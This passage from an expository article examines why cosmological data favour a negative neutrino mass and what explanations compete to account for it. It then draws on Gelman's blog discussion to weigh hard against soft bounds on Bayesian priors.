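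The data also favour the normal ordering over the inverted one by about ten to one. This ratio assumes that the standard cosmological model is right and that one of the two orderings is correct. If the model is wrong, both orderings may fit the data poorly, and the ratio would then show only which fits better.

Later analyses have mostly kept the hard bound at zero, and it still affects their results. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026) reports limits of 0.36 eV from DESI alone and 0.10 eV with the CMB, both from posteriors that press against zero. In *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the DESI data favour a positive mass when combined with minimal outside information, but adding the CMB moves the posterior peak back to zero.

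### Competing explanations

The negative values may come from a flaw in the data. *Living at the Edge* (2024) called the preference for negative masses "not yet compelling" and suggested that a wrong cosmological model might be responsible. It recommended a test using a version of the CMB analysis that doesn't show unexpectedly strong lensing. Elbers and colleagues ran the extended model with that version a year later and got −0.067 eV, which is closer to zero but still negative. So excess lensing seems to explain only part of the result.

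DESI's distances are the other main contributor, because they are smaller than expected from the CMB data if neutrinos have positive mass. *The Cosmological Preference for Negative Neutrino Mass* (2024) argued that more DESI data would probably not make the estimate positive, barring a major systematic error. The estimate from the second data release was still negative. According to Elbers and colleagues, the distances would need an unknown error of more than 1% to explain the mismatch, far larger than any known error.

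A third explanation concerns the optical depth, a measure of how much of the CMB's light scattered off electrons on its way to us. A higher optical depth would mean the early universe had stronger fluctuations, which would produce more lensing and allow for massive neutrinos. Elbers and colleagues found that raising the optical depth from the Planck satellite's value of about 0.054 to 0.074 reduces the conflict from 3.0 to 1.7 standard deviations.

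In *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe*, Sullivan, de Belsunce and Ivanov (2026) set aside Planck's large-scale polarization data and used a prior of 0.11 ± 0.006 for the optical depth. They found a total neutrino mass of 0.10 eV, about two standard deviations above zero, without changing the standard cosmological model. But they chose 0.11 partly because it makes the inferred mass positive, so the positive result isn't independent support for that value. The value also conflicts strongly with the data they left out.

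The explanation that has received the most attention is that dark energy changes over time, which alters the universe's expansion history in ways that can offset the effect of neutrino mass. Using a common two-parameter description of changing dark energy, Elbers and colleagues got an estimate of 0.00 eV with an uncertainty of about 0.09 eV, which is compatible with the experiments. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2026) also finds that the conflict shrinks to about one standard deviation in this model.

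*Cosmological preference for a positive neutrino mass at 2.7σ* (2025) combines a model of changing dark energy with further supernova and lensing data, and finds evidence for a positive mass. Yang Lun's newspaper report on the work's journal publication, *我科研团队获得中微子总质量约0.1电子伏特的新线索* (2026), gives the estimate as about 0.098 eV, or 0.082 eV with a method that doesn't average over a prior. The analysis also let the effective number of neutrino types vary. With a constant dark energy density, the same data mainly gave an upper limit.

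Some changes to dark energy do not have this effect. In *Exploring the Limits*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in which dark energy and dark matter exchange energy. With a prior from −1.5 to 1.5 eV, all three favoured negative values for every combination of data, and no 95% interval reached the experimental minimum. Bounding the prior at zero would have made it harder to tell that these models fail while the two-parameter description largely succeeds.

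All of these explanations keep neutrino masses at or above zero and revise either the data or the cosmological model instead. The hard bound is therefore right for anyone who trusts the rest of the model and wants to estimate neutrino masses. Removing the bound is a good way to test whether that trust is justified.

### Hard and soft bounds in practice

A hard bound that neither logic nor physics requires can distort a posterior. For example, *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors* (2017), a post on Gelman's blog, restricts a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to values between −1 and 2. The mean rises to 0.23 and the standard deviation falls to 0.73. Limits of −1 and 1 would leave the mean at 0 but still understate the uncertainty.

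One of Stan's developers suspects that people choose narrow limits because they are used to maximum likelihood. Limits have no effect on a maximum likelihood estimate as long as the best-fitting value is inside them. But a posterior mean depends on the whole distribution, so cutting off one tail moves the mean even if the peak is well within the limits.

In the comments on the post, Gelman says that a uniform prior from 0 to 1 can be reasonable for a probability. For a parameter that is merely unlikely to be large, he would replace a uniform prior from −10 to 10 with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, which leaves about 5% of the probability beyond the old limits. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he advises using a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 for a parameter that is probably between 0 and 1 but could be outside that range.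 This bound is very soft, since about a third of the probability lies outside the range.

Gelman is also wary of hard bounds on quantities that seem to have an obvious sign. For example, raising the price of a product should reduce its sales, but the data may show a positive relationship if the model doesn't account for quality, because better products often cost more and sell well. As with the neutrinos, the analyst can see from the "wrong" sign that something is missing. Requiring the effect of price to be negative would conceal the problem.

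The documentation for one of Stan's companion packages advises against uniform priors unless the data are very strong, because they treat implausible values the same as plausible ones. How much a bound matters also depends on the data. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) makes this point about priors in general. If Ann's coin had landed heads 20 times in 100 instead of 70, her limit of 0.5 would have made almost no difference, because even with Bob's prior, the posterior probability of a value above 0.5 would have been less than one in a billion.

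Some hard bounds are also worth keeping. The statistician Radford Neal commented on the post that someone who really believes a parameter is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval, and nowhere else, should use a uniform prior. He thought the problem was that people use such priors without believing them. A Stan developer replied that scientists rarely have this kind of knowledge. They may say that a value is between −5 and 5 but, when pressed, say they expect about 1 and would be very surprised by 10.

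Sometimes a model can't work without a hard bound. Thomas Lumley, another commenter, described studies that trace air pollution to its sources. Researchers measure the amounts of substances such as arsenic in the air, then estimate how much each source contributes and what its smoke contains. None of these amounts can be negative, and some are practically zero. Without these bounds, many combinations of sources could fit the measurements equally well, including some with a negative amount of wood smoke, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which was right.
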